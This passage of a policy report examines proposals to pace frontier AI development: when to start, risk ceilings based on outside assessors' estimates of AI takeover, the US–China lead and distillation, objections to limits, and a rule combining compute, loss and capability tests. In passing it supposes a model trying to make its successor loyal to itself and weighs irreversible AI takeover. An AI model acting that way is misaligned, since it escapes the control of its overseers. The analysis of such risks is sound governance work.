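The group is confident that strict pacing should begin around the point it calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think strict pacing would clearly be worthwhile already, while others expect that it would currently make little difference or do slight good.

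Waiting for the late stage is risky because the government may change its mind, or may recognise the milestone only after companies have passed a more dangerous one. METR had difficulty deciding whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold, which suggests that late recognition is a real risk. Starting early also gives regulators practice. But an early slowdown uses up some of the lead over China that a later one would need. All members of the group support moderate trials now, such as a safety minimum of 5 to 20 per cent.

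Scher and colleagues would stop much earlier, before any system can automate AI research. They worry that if countries wait, chips will spread and AI will speed up its own development, and monitoring may no longer work.

### Pace or risk

The AI Futures Project's fourth option, which it considers best in principle, would limit risk directly. Several outside assessors would each estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a ceiling, such as 1 per cent a month.

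This would reward companies for reducing danger in ways that a speed limit ignores. A company could proceed quickly if it had a strong safety case. If the company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, it would have a reason to stop using that model, whereas a speed limit would only require it to improve the model slowly. Companies might also agree to use a safer method even if it needed ten times as much compute.

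The group derives the 1 per cent figure from an example with three frontier companies. It supposes that full-speed development would carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that this rule could reduce the chance to about 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. If each company ran a risk of 1 per cent a month, their combined risk would reach 40 per cent in about 17 months. If the dangerous period lasted three years, it would reach about 66 per cent. A monthly ceiling therefore also needs a limit on total risk, because slower progress could otherwise increase the total by prolonging the dangerous period.

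The group acknowledges that 1 per cent is enormous. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A more practical objection is that nobody can yet measure this risk reliably. The METR risk report that the group cites as a precedent contains no numerical estimate. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent. The average is 3.7 per cent, so the company must stop. Without the most worried assessor, the average is 0.55 per cent, and it may continue. Companies would therefore have an incentive to press for less worried assessors. A hostile government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is harder under a compute rule that treats everyone alike. The AI Futures Project concedes these points and recommends starting with simpler limits.

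### Would a slower United States lose its lead?

In December 2026, ChinaTalk examined what would happen to Chinese AI if American companies slowed down. Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk suspects the true gap is about two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months.

The gap would be larger if Chinese companies could not learn from American ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation has helped China catch up by about 6.5 months, based on the little evidence available, such as DeepSeek's experiments. ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American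 work to follow.

ChinaTalk says even this may understate the dependence. It compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Besides distilling models, they can buy training data and reinforcement-learning tasks more cheaply a few months later, pick up ideas from published research, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk is not convinced by some people's reply that Chinese companies simply use their compute better, since companies with more compute can run more experiments and so should find more improvements.

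ChinaTalk expects limits on inputs such as compute to take away part of the United States' lead, but probably not all of it. Each step in ability needs several times more compute, so a large cut in compute would shorten the lead less than it might seem to. On the Institute for Progress figures, a 16-fold compute advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, so halving American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months.

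The conclusion is much less certain for a severe limit. By the same calculation, the 13-fold cut in Anthropic's research compute would remove about 12 months of advantage, nearly all that compute provides. Chinese companies would then have less new American work to follow, which would reduce the loss. The AI Futures Project, which proposed the shares, estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped completely, while Scher and colleagues put it at around six months. Both estimates imply that strict domestic pacing could only be temporary, and the AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up again if China was about to overtake them.

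Release delays affect the gap differently. If following American models saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose access to about six months' worth of newer models they could learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects delays to preserve the real gap and perhaps widen it. American companies would lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

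This reasoning depends on how much distillation still helps. Anthropic says its new safeguards may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that reduction lasts, a release delay would deprive Chinese companies of less. But coding agents are hard to protect, because customers can see an agent's code and actions even when its reasoning is hidden. In September, Anthropic disclosed a campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and other long tasks.

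Security could matter more than speed. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to protect their models from foreign governments, so a faster race might give China the strongest models soon after they are built. Amodei wants any slowdown to come with chip export controls and better protection against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

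### The case against any limit

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call, saying "whoever wins AI wins". On this view, AI brings so much power that coming second is more dangerous than moving too fast. ChinaTalk's figures weaken the argument against a moderate limit, but they don't rebut the view that any loss of the lead is too much.

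The Chinese state newspaper Global Times opposed the call, describing the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and keep control of frontier AI in Washington. This objection is a serious obstacle to any limit that needs China's agreement, and Amodei's support for export controls makes it harder to dismiss.

Other critics doubt the danger itself. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports scepticism about Anthropic's claim that AI may soon design its own successors. If the sceptics are right, a limit meant to prevent this would delay useful products unnecessarily.

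In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wants regulation but objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Whether a limit preserves the leader's advantage depends on its form. If every company may improve by at most 12 points a year, a rival that is 10 points behind can never catch up with a leader that uses its full allowance. Under a fixed ceiling on capability, the leader has to wait at the ceiling, and the rival can catch up.

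### Several measures in one rule

A rule can use different measures for different purposes. In 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended compute as a first filter that spares small companies the cost of safety tests, but opposed using it as the only test of whether a company may release a model. A limit on pace could start with the same filter and then apply other measures.

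| Job in the rule | Measure | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who must report | Planned training compute and total research compute | Early notice, including of models meant only for in-house use |
| Pause pretraining for a review | Prediction loss, in bits per byte on neutral text | Notice of better methods before training ends |
| Decide whether training or use may continue | Capability score after post-training | Gains that loss misses, and a way to clear a wasted run |
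| Limit how often AI improves AI | Time since the model finished training | A brake that needs no capability score |
| Decide when to test again | Share of research that AI does | Warning that the next model may arrive sooner |

Suppose a company announces a large training run. If the model's loss falls to the agreed limit halfway through, the company pauses training while evaluators fine-tune and test a checkpoint, then continues if the model is weak. If the loss never reaches the limit but post-training later raises the capability score by 9 points, the capability test detects the change. The company then has to meet the safety condition before it uses the model, and wait before using it for research.

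A small company that copied a rival's model might never use enough compute to trigger the filter. To cover that company, the rule would need a second criterion, such as a capability test for any released model that scored close to the frontier.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens when the measures give conflicting results. Suppose loss and capability tests each miss a dangerous advance 20 per cent of the time and each raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, independently. If one alarm is enough to stop a company, the rule misses 4 per cent of dangerous advances and stops harmless work 19 per cent of the time. If two are required, false stops fall to 1 per cent but misses rise to 36 per cent. As a compromise, one alarm could trigger more testing and two could stop the work. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a company that wanted to hide its progress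 would try to keep both readings low.
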